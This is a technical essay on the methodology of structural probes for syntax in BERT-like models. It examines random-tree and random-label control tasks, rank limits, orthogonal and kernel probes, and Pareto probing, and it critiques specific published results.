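Hewitt and Liang's random labels suit a probe that makes one prediction per word. A structural probe predicts a distance for every pair of words, 276 of them in a 24-word sentence, and these distances must be consistent with a single tree. For example, if two words are each one edge away from a third, they must be two edges apart. The random attachments used for edge prediction don't meet this condition.

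Assigning a random distance to each pair of words doesn't produce a control task for trees, because a table of random distances will almost never match any tree. Labels fixed in advance for "the" and "dog" also can't determine whether the two words share an edge. That depends on the rest of the sentence, because every edge in a tree limits where the others can go.

A control can avoid this problem by drawing a new random tree for every sentence, by assigning a random label to each pair of word types instead of using a tree, or by computing a tree from random numbers assigned to word types. Published studies have used random trees and random pair labels, but both are so hard to learn that a low score means little.

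### A random tree for every sentence

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, trained structural probes on BERT-large with the 12,543 training sentences of the English Web Treebank. They used the real dependency trees and, as a control, a randomly generated tree for each sentence. Some probes predicted the distances between words, and others predicted each word's depth (its distance from the root). The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and correct values at the best layer, for the standard probe and for an orthogonal version explained below.

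| Target | Sentences | Standard probe | Orthogonal probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency distance | Held-out | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Dependency depth | Held-out | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Random-tree distance | Training | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Random-tree depth | Training | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Random-tree distance | Held-out | – | 0.15 |
| Random-tree depth | Held-out | – | 0.00 |

The main comparison is between the dependency scores on held-out sentences and the random-tree scores on training sentences. The random trees are scored on training sentences because a new sentence contains no information about its random tree, so memorisation can only be detected on sentences the probe was trained on. Limisiewicz and Mareček conclude from the low correlations for random trees that the probes extract structures from BERT and do not memorise them.

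However, selectivity compares scores on the same held-out sentences, so the difference between these two scores does not measure it. Subtracting 0.24 from 0.84 mixes how well the probe generalises on one task with how well it memorises on the other. On held-out sentences, the random-tree score is at chance.

The training procedure also holds the random-tree score down. Limisiewicz and Mareček cut the learning rate after any epoch in which the loss on separate validation sentences did not reach a new minimum, and stopped training after three such cuts in a row. Memorising random trees cannot reduce that loss, because the validation sentences have unrelated trees. Training will therefore tend to stop soon after memorisation is the only thing left to learn. The low correlations may reflect this stopping rule as much as the probe.

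### What the generator gives away

The score on a random-tree control also depends on how the generator samples trees. If all trees over *n* words are equally likely, any tree the probe predicts for a new sentence has an expected UUAS of 2/*n*, or 8.3 per cent for 24 words. The left-to-right chain does no better, although Hewitt and Manning found that it scores 48.9 on real English trees.

Other generators produce trees that are partly predictable from word order. If each word attaches to a randomly chosen earlier word, the second word must attach to the first, the third has a one-in-two chance of attaching to the second, and so on. In a 24-word sentence, a chain linking each word to the next therefore gets 16 per cent of the edges right, twice the chance level. Later words also tend to lie deeper in the tree. A probe could learn both patterns from word position, which structural probes recover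 from BERT-large with a correlation of about 0.98.

*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* does not explain how the random trees were generated, and neither does the documentation in its code repository. The held-out scores suggest that a word's position in the sentence was little help in predicting the trees, at least for depth. If later words had been deeper, the probe would have predicted depth in new sentences fairly well, but the correlation between predicted and actual depth was −0.002.

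The held-out correlation for distance is 0.151, which seems to suggest the opposite. Limisiewicz and Mareček noticed that distance also scores higher than depth on the training sentences, and they suggest that the probes learn basic properties of trees, such as how two distances of 1 combine into a distance of 2. It is hard to see how this would help, because the probe can't use the way distances combine to work out which words are close together in a random tree.

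The metric may be responsible. For each word, DSpr. compares the predicted and correct rankings of the sentence's words by distance from it. If the word itself is included, at distance zero, it comes first in both rankings. In a sentence of *n* words, the expected correlation is then 3/(*n* + 1), even if the rankings are otherwise unrelated. Averaged over sentence lengths from 5 to 50, this comes to 0.146, almost exactly the reported score. Depth has no such guaranteed match, which would explain why it scores zero.

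Another result fits this explanation. When Limisiewicz and Mareček removed half of the dimensions that the probe had selected, the random-tree correlation on held-out sentences fell only from 0.151 to 0.150. They infer that the information is widely dispersed, but the correlation would also hold steady if there were no information. In that case, the standard probe's 0.24 on the training trees would be only about 0.1 above the score expected with no information.

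### The orthogonal probe

The orthogonal probe comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a product of three simpler ones:

$$B = U D V^\top$$

*U* and *V* are orthogonal, which means that they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. *D* is diagonal and stretches or shrinks each axis separately. Substituting this into the structural probe's squared distance gives

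$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = (h_i-h_j)^\top V D^\top U^\top U D V^\top (h_i-h_j)$$

Because *U* is orthogonal, $U^\top U$ is the identity matrix and drops out. A final rotation cannot change the distances between points. With $\bar d$ for the diagonal of *D* and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, what remains is

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \left\| \bar d \odot V^\top (h_i-h_j) \right\|^2$$

Limisiewicz and Mareček train *V* and the scaling vector $\bar d$ directly. *V* turns the space so that the useful directions line up with the axes, and each entry of $\bar d$ sets the weight of one axis. During training, a penalty keeps *V* close to orthogonal:

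$$\lambda\left(\|V^\top V - I\|_F^2 + \|V V^\top - I\|_F^2\right)$$

The two terms add up the squared differences between each product and the identity matrix *I*, and λ is set to 1.

The two probes recover syntax equally well. Their correlations for dependency distance are 0.843 and 0.842, and their UUAS is 82.3 for the standard probe and 82.5 for the orthogonal one. The orthogonal probe fits the random trees less well, especially their depths, where its training correlation is 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the standard probe. Limisiewicz and Mareček therefore call it more selective and less prone to memorisation.

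They also point out, correctly, that an orthogonal matrix has fewer degrees of freedom than an unconstrained one, but this doesn't reduce the range of distances that the probe can produce. In 1,024 dimensions, *V* has 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776 degrees of freedom, and the scaling vector adds 1,024, for a total of 524,800. The standard probe's distances depend on *B* only through the symmetric matrix $M = B^\top B$, which also has 1,024 × 1,025 / 2 = 524,800 independent entries, so the two probes have the same capacity on a single task.

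If the orthogonal probe memorises less, the cause must lie in how it trains. Its loss is not convex, as a reviewer pointed out, so training can settle on a suboptimal solution. Most entries of the scaling vector also shrink to zero, leaving fewer dimensions in use. If the control stops training early, a probe that learns slowly could easily look like one with less capacity to memorise.

Sharing one *V* between tasks does reduce capacity. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained a single orthogonal probe on eight targets, which were both distance and depth for syntax, word position, random trees and a hierarchy of word meanings. Each extra target added only a scaling vector of 1,024 numbers. The training correlation for random-tree distance was 0.218 with joint training, almost the same as the 0.222 with separate training. This is another hint that the low random-tree scores were not due to a lack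 of parameters.

### Why random trees are hard to memorise

Even with unlimited training, a structural probe could not memorise a large treebank of random trees. Since *n* words have $n^{n-2}$ possible trees, picking out one of them takes

$$(n-2)\log_2 n$$

bits, or about 101 bits for 24 words. The 39,832 training sentences of the Penn Treebank average about 24 words, counting punctuation. Random trees for all of them would hold about 4.0 million bits, and somewhat more once the variation in length is included, because long sentences add more than short ones save.

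A full-rank distance map on 1,024 dimensions has 524,800 free parameters, so each would have to store nearly 8 bits about the trees. A 32-bit number can hold that much in principle. But the squared distance is a weighted sum of the entries of *M*, so fitting it is a form of linear regression. The 39,832 sentences, with 276 pairs each, supply about 11 million distances to fit, or about 21 for each free parameter.

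A least-squares regression on pure noise explains a share of the variance roughly equal to the number of unknowns divided by the number of targets. Here that is just under 5 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. This resembles the correlations in the table only by coincidence, since those come from a smaller treebank and a different measure. The estimate is rough because the probe uses a different loss and the distances within a tree are not independent, but it still shows that a probe with over half a million parameters would do badly on this control even if it used all of them to memorise.

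A probe needs far less capacity to learn a general parsing rule, such as placing determiners close to nouns, than to memorize random trees, because one rule helps with thousands of sentences. A probe that fails on random trees could still have learned a set of such rules from the treebank, so the failure does not show that it reads trees already encoded in the vectors.

Labels for word types also take far fewer bits to specify than random trees. Hewitt and Liang's three attachment behaviours take about 1.6 bits per word type, or 79,000 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000, which is a fiftieth of what the random trees require. Hewitt and Liang contrasted their tasks with a 2017 study by Zhang and colleagues, which tested whether neural networks can fit labels with no structure. Giving each sentence a random tree is a test of that earlier kind. It measures how much noise a probe can fit, which is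 of little use for judging what the probe does with words that recur.

### A random label for every pair of words

Control tasks for word pairs again rely on recurring words. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (Arps, Samih and colleagues, 2022) studies constituency trees, which group words into nested phrases. For two words in a sentence, the probe predicts which of 28 types the smallest phrase containing both belongs to, such as noun phrase or clause. The probe is a linear classifier whose input is the two words' vectors joined end to end.

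The control task assigns each pair of word types one random label, drawn in about the same proportions as the real labels. The pair "the" and "sold", for example, gets the same label in every sentence. The labels don't have to form a tree because the probe predicts each pair separately. The control accuracies below are accuracy on the real task minus selectivity.

| Model | Accuracy | Control | Selectivity |
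|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 24.5 | 59.9 |
| BERT | 83.0 | 22.4 | 60.6 |
| DistilBERT | 83.0 | 25.8 | 57.2 |
| XLNet | 83.3 | 15.3 | 68.0 |

Arps and colleagues take the large gaps to show that the probe is not memorising the task. Selectivity for RoBERTa was only 16.9 on a related task with one label per word, where the probe marks the beginnings and ends of phrases. They acknowledge that the control for pairs is harder, since a text contains more pairs of word types than word types.

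The number of pairs is only one difficulty. A linear classifier on two joined vectors scores each label by adding a contribution from each word, so it cannot store a label for one particular combination. Many of the test pairs will also be missing from the 100,000 training pairs, and no classifier can infer their labels.

The control scores may therefore be little better than a constant guess. Among the common phrase types, "clause" is the right answer for about 40 per cent of the test pairs. Arps and colleagues sampled their training pairs halfway between the natural proportions and equal shares for all 28 types. If clauses are about as common in the training text as in the test pairs, they make up around 22 per cent of the sample, and always answering "clause" would get about that share of the random labels right. Subtracting a control score near that level again amounts to subtracting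 chance.

Two other baselines are more informative, and their results cannot be inferred from a selectivity of 60. The probe on RoBERTa still reached 66.5 per cent when given only the left-hand word of each pair, so much of its success does not require relating two words. The probe on both words reached 57.9 per cent on a version of BERT with random transformer weights.

A structural probe's limited capacity would make it hard to store a random value for every pair of word types. The full-rank map has 524,800 free parameters, which equals the number of pairs among only 1,025 word types. A vocabulary of ordinary size has vastly more pairs, although many never occur together. Taking the minimum spanning tree of the random values in each sentence would produce valid trees, but the values would be just as hard to store.

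### Turning a tree into one label per word

Constituency trees can avoid pairs altogether. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023), Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-style models on artificial sentences from a probabilistic grammar of English, so that the models could not learn meaning from their training text. They then trained probes on real sentences from the Penn Treebank.

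For each word, the probe considers the smallest phrase that the word shares with its left-hand neighbour and the smallest that it shares with its right-hand neighbour. It predicts how much deeper in the tree the right-hand phrase lies than the left-hand one. Together these differences describe the shape of the whole tree with one number per word, so the ordinary control applies. Zhao and colleagues gave each word type a random label of −1, 0 or 1. The table shows percentages for a linear probe and a small neural network with 16 hidden units, both applied to a 12-layer model.

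| Layer | Linear: accuracy | Control | Selectivity | Network: accuracy | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6 | 75.8 | −15.2 | 61.6 | 86.1 | −24.5 |
| 1 | 76.0 | 67.7 | 8.3 | 77.1 | 79.3 | −2.2 |
| 6 | 80.3 | 60.8 | 19.5 | 81.5 | 65.3 | 16.2 |
| 9 | 80.1 | 59.5 | 20.6 | 81.0 | 69.3 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 79.9 | 60.8 | 19.1 | 77.6 | 68.7 | 8.9 |

These controls are learnable, and their selectivities are much smaller than those for random pair labels. The linear probe is more selective than the network at every layer. Its selectivity rises by 35.8 points from layer 0 to layer 9, but only 19.5 of those points come from better predictions about trees. The other 16.3 come from a lower control score, probably because words are harder to identify from the later vectors.

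Zhao and colleagues also tested how well a probe can parse from simple cues, which random labels cannot measure. They gave the small network the layer-0 vectors of a word and its two neighbours, which contain only the identities and positions of the three words. Its F1 score for recovering phrases averaged 63.9 per sentence. F1 combines the share of correct phrases found with the share of predicted phrases that are correct. With the usual input of one word plus an end-of-sentence marker, layer 0 gave 39.3 and the best layer 71.3. A probe given three neighbouring words can therefore learn a good deal of parsing from a treebank without using the model's later layers.

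Another control task assigns each pair of word types a random value between 0 and 1. In the real task, the probe receives the first and last words of a span and predicts how likely the grammar is to treat the span as a phrase. For two-word spans, the linear probe's correlation was 0.88 on the real task and 0.62 on the control. For ten-word spans, it was 0.51 on the real task and 0.58 on the control, so selectivity was negative. The network probe did better on ten-word spans, with 0.77 on the real task and 0.68 on the control.

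These control correlations are suspiciously high. The linear probe can only add up separate contributions from the two words, and most pairs of words will rarely, if ever, occur exactly nine positions apart in both the training and test sentences, so independent random values should be almost impossible to predict. The selectivities for spans are hard to interpret without an explanation of how the probe predicted the random values.

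### A tree computed from random numbers

The word-level labels of Zhao and colleagues define a tree, although their control task scores only the labels. Adding the labels from left to right gives a depth for each gap between words. Splitting the sentence at the gap with the smallest depth, then splitting each part the same way, produces nested phrases. A similar approach can provide a control task of valid dependency trees for a structural probe.

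One way to build a control tree is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each word type and attach each word to the nearest word with a lower number. The word with the lowest number is the root. If two lower-numbered words are equally near, the word attaches to the one on the left. If a word occurs twice in a sentence, its first occurrence counts as slightly lower. For example, let "the" have 0.7, "dog" 0.2, "chased" 0.9 and "cats" 0.4. In "the dog chased cats", "the" attaches to "dog". "Chased" has a lower-numbered word on each side, so it attaches to "dog", on the left. "Cats" also attaches to "dog", because "chased" has a higher number. The other three words are each one edge from "dog" and two edges from one another.

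The result is always a tree, because every word except the lowest-numbered one has exactly one head, and that head has a lower number. A path from head to head therefore cannot loop and must end at the lowest-numbered word. The tree also depends on the whole sentence. In "the cats chased dog", both "the" and "chased" attach to "cats", which attaches to "dog", so "the" is now two edges from "dog" even though the four words have the same numbers as before.

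A probe could apply what it has memorised to new sentences, so both tasks can use the same held-out text. Only the order of the numbers matters, and specifying an order for 50,000 word types takes about 0.7 million bits, compared with 4 million for the random trees. As with random labels, words missing from the training data limit the possible score. They lower it more here because an unfamiliar word with a low number also changes the heads of the words around it.

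The rule produces too many short edges, which is a serious flaw. If no word repeats in a 24-word sentence, the left-to-right chain would score about 68 per cent on the rule's trees, compared with 8.3 per cent on uniform random trees and 48.9 per cent on real ones. A probe could therefore get a high UUAS from position alone, without remembering any numbers. Each task would need its own chain baseline, or the rule would have to favour longer edges.

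If a probe clearly beat that baseline on held-out sentences, it would have built trees that there is no reason to expect a language model to compute. Its score on real syntax would be weak evidence that the model's vectors encode trees. A failure would be harder to interpret. The probe calculates each distance from two vectors, but the attachment of "cats" to "dog" also depends on the number of the word between them. A probe might be unable to learn this rule and still learn easier ones from a treebank.

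## Choosing the rank and form of the probe

Control tasks estimate how much a probe can learn on its own. Researchers can also limit this in advance by making the probe smaller. For a structural probe, the simplest way is to remove rows from *B*.

### What a rank limit removes

A matrix *B* with *k* rows turns each word vector of length *d* into *k* numbers. If two words differ only in directions that *B* maps to zero, the probe places them at distance zero. On BERT-large, a probe with 64 rows keeps 64 of 1,024 dimensions, although these can be any 64 directions in the space, learned in training.

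The matrix has *kd* entries, but they are not all free parameters. Rotating the *k* outputs leaves every distance unchanged, and a rotation in *k* dimensions has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. This leaves

$$kd - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

free parameters. For *k* = 64 and *d* = 1,024 the result is 63,520, about an eighth of the square matrix's 524,800.

Hewitt and Manning trained probes with different maximum ranks on three models and found no gain in UUAS beyond 64 or 128. They call this rank surprisingly low and note "with curiosity" that all three models seem to need about the same rank.

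The result is mild evidence against memorisation. Removing seven eighths of the square matrix's free parameters does not lower the score on new sentences, so the score cannot depend on that extra capacity. But the remaining 63,520 parameters are still enough for memorisation. Storing one of Hewitt and Liang's three attachment behaviours for each of 50,000 word types would take only about 1.2 bits per parameter, and general rules would take far less.

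Later studies often use 64 rows by default. Vigneaux and colleagues do so for all five of their main models, but their probes still differ in capacity. The probe has 47,136 free parameters on BERT-base and 260,128 on GPT-J-6B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries.

A low-rank result also needs a control, because a random matrix with few rows can preserve a lot of information. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) ran such a control for word meanings in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. They trained a matrix to bring together the vectors for occurrences of a word that share a sense, such as "die" meaning a cube for games, and then assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average vector. With 64 rows the trained matrix scored 70.2 per cent and a random one 68.0, so most of the performance at that size did not depend on training. With 16 rows the scores were 65.3 and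 61.0.

For trees, training matters much more. Limisiewicz and Mareček tried a probe that could reweight BERT-large's own coordinates but not rotate the space first. It reached a DSpr. of 0.51, compared with 0.84 for the full probe.

### How many dimensions a tree needs

Part of the rank curve follows from geometry. Coenen and colleagues prove that any tree with *n* nodes can be embedded in *n* − 1 dimensions so that the squared distance between any two nodes exactly equals their tree distance. They use the perpendicular unit edges described in the first section, with one dimension for each edge. They place the root at the origin and every other word at its head's position plus the vector for the edge between them.

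For "the dog chased cats", this puts "chased" at (0, 0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0, 0), "cats" at (0, 1, 0) and "the" at (1, 0, 1). "The" and "cats" differ by 1 in all three coordinates, so their squared distance is 3, the same as their tree distance.

Fewer dimensions will not do. Coenen and colleagues point out that any two exact fits of the same tree have the same shape, and a short calculation shows what this implies. Take two edges, *a*–*b* and *c*–*d*, where *b* and *c* are the nearer ends and lie *m* edges apart. The squared distances in an exact fit determine the dot product of the two edge vectors:

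$$(b-a)\cdot(d-c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m+2) + m - (m+1) - (m+1)\right] = 0$$

Every edge is therefore perpendicular to every other, and *n* − 1 perpendicular edges need *n* − 1 dimensions.

A 24-word sentence thus needs a rank of at least 23, and a 50-word sentence, the longest that counts towards DSpr., needs 49. A probe with 64 rows can exactly fit sentences of up to 65 words. The curve flattens just where the matrix has enough rows for nearly every sentence in the treebank. This would also explain why three different models need about the same rank, since the minimum depends on the trees, not the model.

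The plateau is therefore poor evidence of how much of a model's space is used for syntax, although Hewitt and Manning interpret larger values of *k* as meaning that more of it is. Plotting the curve separately for short and long sentences would be a simple check. If geometry sets the plateau, short sentences should reach it at a much lower rank.

However, Hewitt and Manning's curve plots UUAS, the share of tree edges recovered, and recovering edges takes far fewer dimensions than matching distances. One dimension is enough for a chain of any length. If the words are evenly spaced on a line, their squared distances are 1, 4, 9 and so on instead of the tree distances 1, 2, 3, but the minimum spanning tree still joins each word to its neighbour. A head with five dependents needs only two dimensions, because if the dependents lie on a circle around the head, 72 degrees apart, each is closer to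 the head than to any other dependent.

An approximate version of the exact construction shows how far the two goals diverge. PAIR, the Google research group that published a companion note to the paper, explains that the edge vectors can be random, because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. With random unit vectors in *k* dimensions, the squared distance between two words *m* edges apart is *m* on average, with a standard deviation of

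$$\sqrt{\frac{2m(m-1)}{k}}$$

In 64 dimensions this is 0.25 for words two edges apart, so the probe would almost never mistake them for neighbours. For words six edges apart it is 0.97, so the probe could confuse them with words five or seven edges apart. Even in 16 dimensions, words two edges apart would look closer than words one edge apart only about one time in fifty.

If BERT stored trees in this way and the probe found the right directions, UUAS should level off well before 64 dimensions. It levels off later, perhaps because the probe is trained to match the distances between all pairs of words and can use extra rows to do so, or perhaps because the encoding is messier. The geometry explains why a probe trained on distances can use about 50 dimensions, but not why it should need that many to recover edges.

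In an exact fit, every edge of the tree would have a squared length of 1, but in BERT-large, Coenen and colleagues found averages from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. Adverbial clauses ("the cookies burned because I forgot them") had some of the shortest edges, and fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries had some of the longest. Vigneaux and colleagues found almost the reverse for recovery in BERT-base, where fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries were among the best-recovered relations and adverbial clauses among the worst. The models differ, but a long edge can still be recovered, because the spanning tree includes it as long as the competing pairs are longer.

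PAIR suggests that the variation could reflect how far apart the words are in the sentence, or that BERT may represent trees whose edges have different weights. Weighted trees can also be fitted exactly, by scaling each edge vector by the square root of its weight, and they need the same number of dimensions.

The directions of the edges might repeat from sentence to sentence. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, reports a suggestion by Chi and colleagues (2020) that the difference between two transformed vectors encodes their grammatical relation. But the directions must also vary with the words or their positions, because one direction per relation could not produce a good fit by itself. In "big old dog", for example, both adjectives modify "dog", so they would land on the same point, at distance 0 from each other instead of 2.

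### Subspaces found with a sparsity penalty

In Limisiewicz and Mareček's orthogonal probe, training determines the rank, because most weights in the scaling vector shrink almost to zero. They removed every axis whose weight was within 0.0001 of zero, which left the scores practically unchanged. They also trained probes with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights; a larger penalty removes more axes. The table gives the number of axes left, with the rank correlation in brackets. As before, the score for random trees comes from the training sentences.

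| Target | No penalty | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency distance | 189 (0.842) | 76 (0.835) | 21 (0.784) | 14 (0.746) |
| Dependency depth | 137 (0.858) | 26 (0.856) | 2 (0.832) | 1 (0.822) |
| Difference in word position | 98 (0.979) | 38 (0.978) | 14 (0.975) | 11 (0.970) |
| Random-tree distance | 399 (0.222) | 116 (0.208) | 20 (0.163) | 13 (0.155) |

The syntactic results fit the geometry well. Reducing the axes from 189 to 76 barely lowers the correlation, and 76 is still above the 49 that a 50-word sentence needs. An exact fit is possible only for sentences of up to 22 words with 21 axes, or 15 words with 14, and the correlation falls accordingly. Depth needs only one axis, because a single coordinate equal to the square root of a word's depth reproduces it exactly, and a one-axis probe gives a correlation of 0.822.

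The figure of 189 axes depends on the penalty, and a probe with fewer than half as many does nearly as well, so it would be a mistake to treat 189 as the size of BERT's syntactic subspace. The choice of axes also matters. When Limisiewicz and Mareček dropped a random half of the 189, the correlation fell to 0.741, well below the correlation for the 76 axes selected by the penalty.

The probe uses the most axes for random trees, which Limisiewicz and Mareček attribute to the capacity that memorisation requires. Geometry cannot explain the difference, since a random tree over *n* words needs *n* − 1 dimensions, just as a dependency tree does. The strongest penalty lowers the random-tree score to 0.155, close to the 0.146 expected from unrelated rankings, while dependency distance keeps about 86 per cent of its margin over 0.146. The penalty thus reduces memorisation much more than it reduces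 the probe's ability to recover syntax.

A probe with few axes could still use simple cues. Eleven axes are enough to order words by their difference in position with a correlation of 0.970, so even a very small probe has room for word order. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one probe on all their targets together, at layer 16, it used 126 axes for dependency distance. It also used 23 of these for difference in position, but none for a hierarchy of word meanings. They explain the overlap with position by noting that a word's place in the sentence often indicates its dependency edges. A probe could use this cue to build trees for itself, although most of the axes for dependency distance lie outside the overlap.

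### Rank limits and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang tested directly whether a lower rank makes probes on ELMo more selective. For tagging, they limited the linear probe's matrix to rank 10, where the 45 tags would allow 45, and they cut the hidden layers of the MLPs from 1,000 units to 10. (The paper's text gives 45 units for the MLPs, but the caption of its results table gives 10.)

| Tagging probe | Accuracy | Control | Selectivity | Selectivity before |
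|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 26.0 |
| MLP-1, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 4.5 |
| MLP-2, 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 4.2 |

Lowering the rank of a probe barely changes its linguistic accuracy but reduces its control accuracy by 7 to 12 points. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the usual probes are far larger than they need to be. A low rank reduces memorisation but does not prevent it, since the smallest linear probe still gets 64 per cent of the random labels right and the 10-unit MLP-1 gets over 80 per cent.

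Rank limits were less useful for predicting dependency edges. Hewitt and Liang chose one only for MLP-2, where a limit of 50 hidden units raised selectivity from 1.9 to 3.0 and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

The success of low-rank probes with part-of-speech tags does not carry over to structural probes. Ten dimensions can separate 45 tags, but they cannot represent the exact tree distances in a sentence with more than 11 words. A rank-10 structural probe may therefore do badly because it has too few dimensions for the tree, regardless of what the vectors encode.

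### Plotting accuracy against complexity

The choice of any single rank is somewhat arbitrary and can determine which representation looks best. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) therefore train many probes on each representation and plot their accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes the representation in one number.

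The result depends on how one measures complexity. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues use three main measures:

- **Rank** is the number of non-zero singular values of the probe's matrix, the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions.
- **Nuclear norm** is the sum of these values. A matrix with singular values 3, 0.1 and 0.1 has rank 3 and nuclear norm 3.2, so the nuclear norm largely ignores directions that the probe hardly uses.
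- **Accuracy on shuffled labels** is the share of randomly permuted training labels that the probe can memorise. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, it shuffles labels between tokens, so "dog" can have different labels in different places, and it scores the probe on its training data.

A rank limit rules out some probes, whereas a nuclear norm penalty only discourages probes with a large nuclear norm. Shuffled labels require no assumption about the probe's form, so researchers can use them to compare linear probes with neural networks.

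They first tried two simple tasks, part-of-speech tagging and arc labelling. In arc labelling, the probe receives two words that share an edge and predicts their grammatical relation. Besides BERT and its relatives, they probed three representations that don't depend on context. FastText gives each word type a vector learned from text, "random" gives it an arbitrary fixed vector, and "one-hot" gives it a vector of zeros with a single 1 in a position unique to that word type.

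With the simplest linear probes, one-hot vectors gave the highest accuracy. For tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues call it nonsensical to conclude that such vectors encode more linguistic structure than BERT's. They explain that a very simple probe can use little beyond a word's identity, which one-hot vectors encode most directly, and that identity alone is enough to predict many of the labels in these tasks. In English, looking up a word's most common tag in the training data gives 86 per cent accuracy, and a similar lookup for arc labels gives 68 per cent.

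A second reason the one-hot vectors appear simple is probably that the penalty leaves out their own parameters. In these experiments, they were the only vectors that training could change. Each word type began with a random vector, which training then adjusted together with the probe. The penalty covers only the probe's matrix, so the word vectors could do much of the fitting without adding to it. For example, doubling all the vectors makes it possible to halve the matrix and its nuclear norm without changing any predictions. BERT's vectors stay fixed, so the penalty on its probes can't be reduced this way.

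Pimentel and colleagues blame the tasks and propose full dependency parsing instead. Their parser passes each word's vector through two small networks, one for its role as a head and one for its role as a dependent. A matrix then scores every possible pair, and the scores give each word a probability distribution over heads. For the complexity measure, they shuffled the heads within each sentence, so the result is generally not a tree. The table gives the English hypervolumes with shuffled labels.

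| Vectors | Tags | Arc labels | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (multilingual) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ALBERT | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| FastText | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| One-hot | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

BERT's lead over fastText grows from 0.04 in tagging to 0.17 in parsing. BERT also leads in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where fastText scores 0.27 and BERT 0.25. The frontiers also differ in shape. In tagging and arc labelling, probes that can memorise little do as well as those that can memorise a lot, while in parsing, accuracy rises with complexity. A single parsing score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the probe's complexity.

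Pimentel and colleagues take the wide gap to show that contextual vectors encode much more usable syntax, but some of the gap must come from word order. FastText, random and one-hot vectors are the same wherever a word appears, and the parser has no other source of information about position. Its input therefore doesn't show which of two nouns is next to "the". BERT's vectors do contain position, which is very useful for parsing English. A fairer baseline would add position to the fastText vectors. The tiny difference between fastText and random vectors, 0.40 against 0.39, suggests that information about words helps this parser very little without information about their order.

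The one-hot problem also persists in parsing, a harder task. When Pimentel and colleagues measured the complexity of linear parsing probes by nuclear norm, one-hot vectors again gave the best results among the most constrained probes. Linear probes also parsed less well than neural networks.

Hewitt and Manning's rank curve already plots accuracy against complexity, but Pimentel and colleagues point out that it lacks simple baselines such as one-hot vectors. The curve shows how accuracy on ELMo and BERT changes with rank, but not how their lead over an untrained network changes. If that lead were widest at low rank, a low-rank probe would be better for comparing trained and untrained networks.

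### The same matrix with a parser's loss

Rank and parameter counts don't reflect how a probe is trained. As the first section described, Hall Maudslay and colleagues turned the probe into a parser by replacing only its loss, which lowered DSpr. but raised UUAS by 11.1 points in English. They infer that changing the loss should not count as making a probe more complex, because the complaint that a probe is too complex seems to be about its parameters.

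The parser and the probe may have had different ranks despite their "identical lightweight parameterisation", because Hall Maudslay and colleagues chose the rank, learning rate and dropout by a random search for each model and language. Choosing these settings by loss also suits the parser poorly. Multiplying *B* by one half halves the parser's distances and therefore its loss, but leaves its trees unchanged, so a lower loss need not mean better trees. The parser still scored higher than the probe on UUAS.

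Hewitt and Manning ran their baselines only with the usual loss, so the parser might also recover more edges from an untrained network. Hall Maudslay and colleagues say that the parser identifies more syntax in BERT, but they did not train it on untrained vectors. It is therefore unclear how much of the 11.1-point gain comes from syntax already in BERT and how much comes from what the parser learned from the treebank.

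### Non-linear probes

A linear map may also be the wrong tool. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, see no reason why BERT should encode trees linearly. A neural network could look for other encodings, but it would bring many more parameters. They instead use kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two vectors as if a non-linear map had first moved them into another space. Any suitable kernel κ defines a distance:

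$$d(h_i,h_j)^2 = \kappa(h_i,h_i) - 2\kappa(h_i,h_j) + \kappa(h_j,h_j)$$

If κ is the dot product of the transformed vectors $Bh_i$ and $Bh_j$, this is the ordinary structural probe. White and colleagues tried three other kernels, all built on the same matrix *B*. They also tested penalties that keep the entries of $B^\top B$ small or push it towards low rank. The best kernel was the radial basis function (RBF), which gives

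$$d(h_i,h_j)^2 = 2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ sets the scale. They trained on the last layer of multilingual BERT with at most 12,000 sentences per language, which is why the scores are far below Hewitt and Manning's.

| Language | Linear: UUAS | RBF: UUAS | Linear: DSpr. | RBF: DSpr. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
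| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

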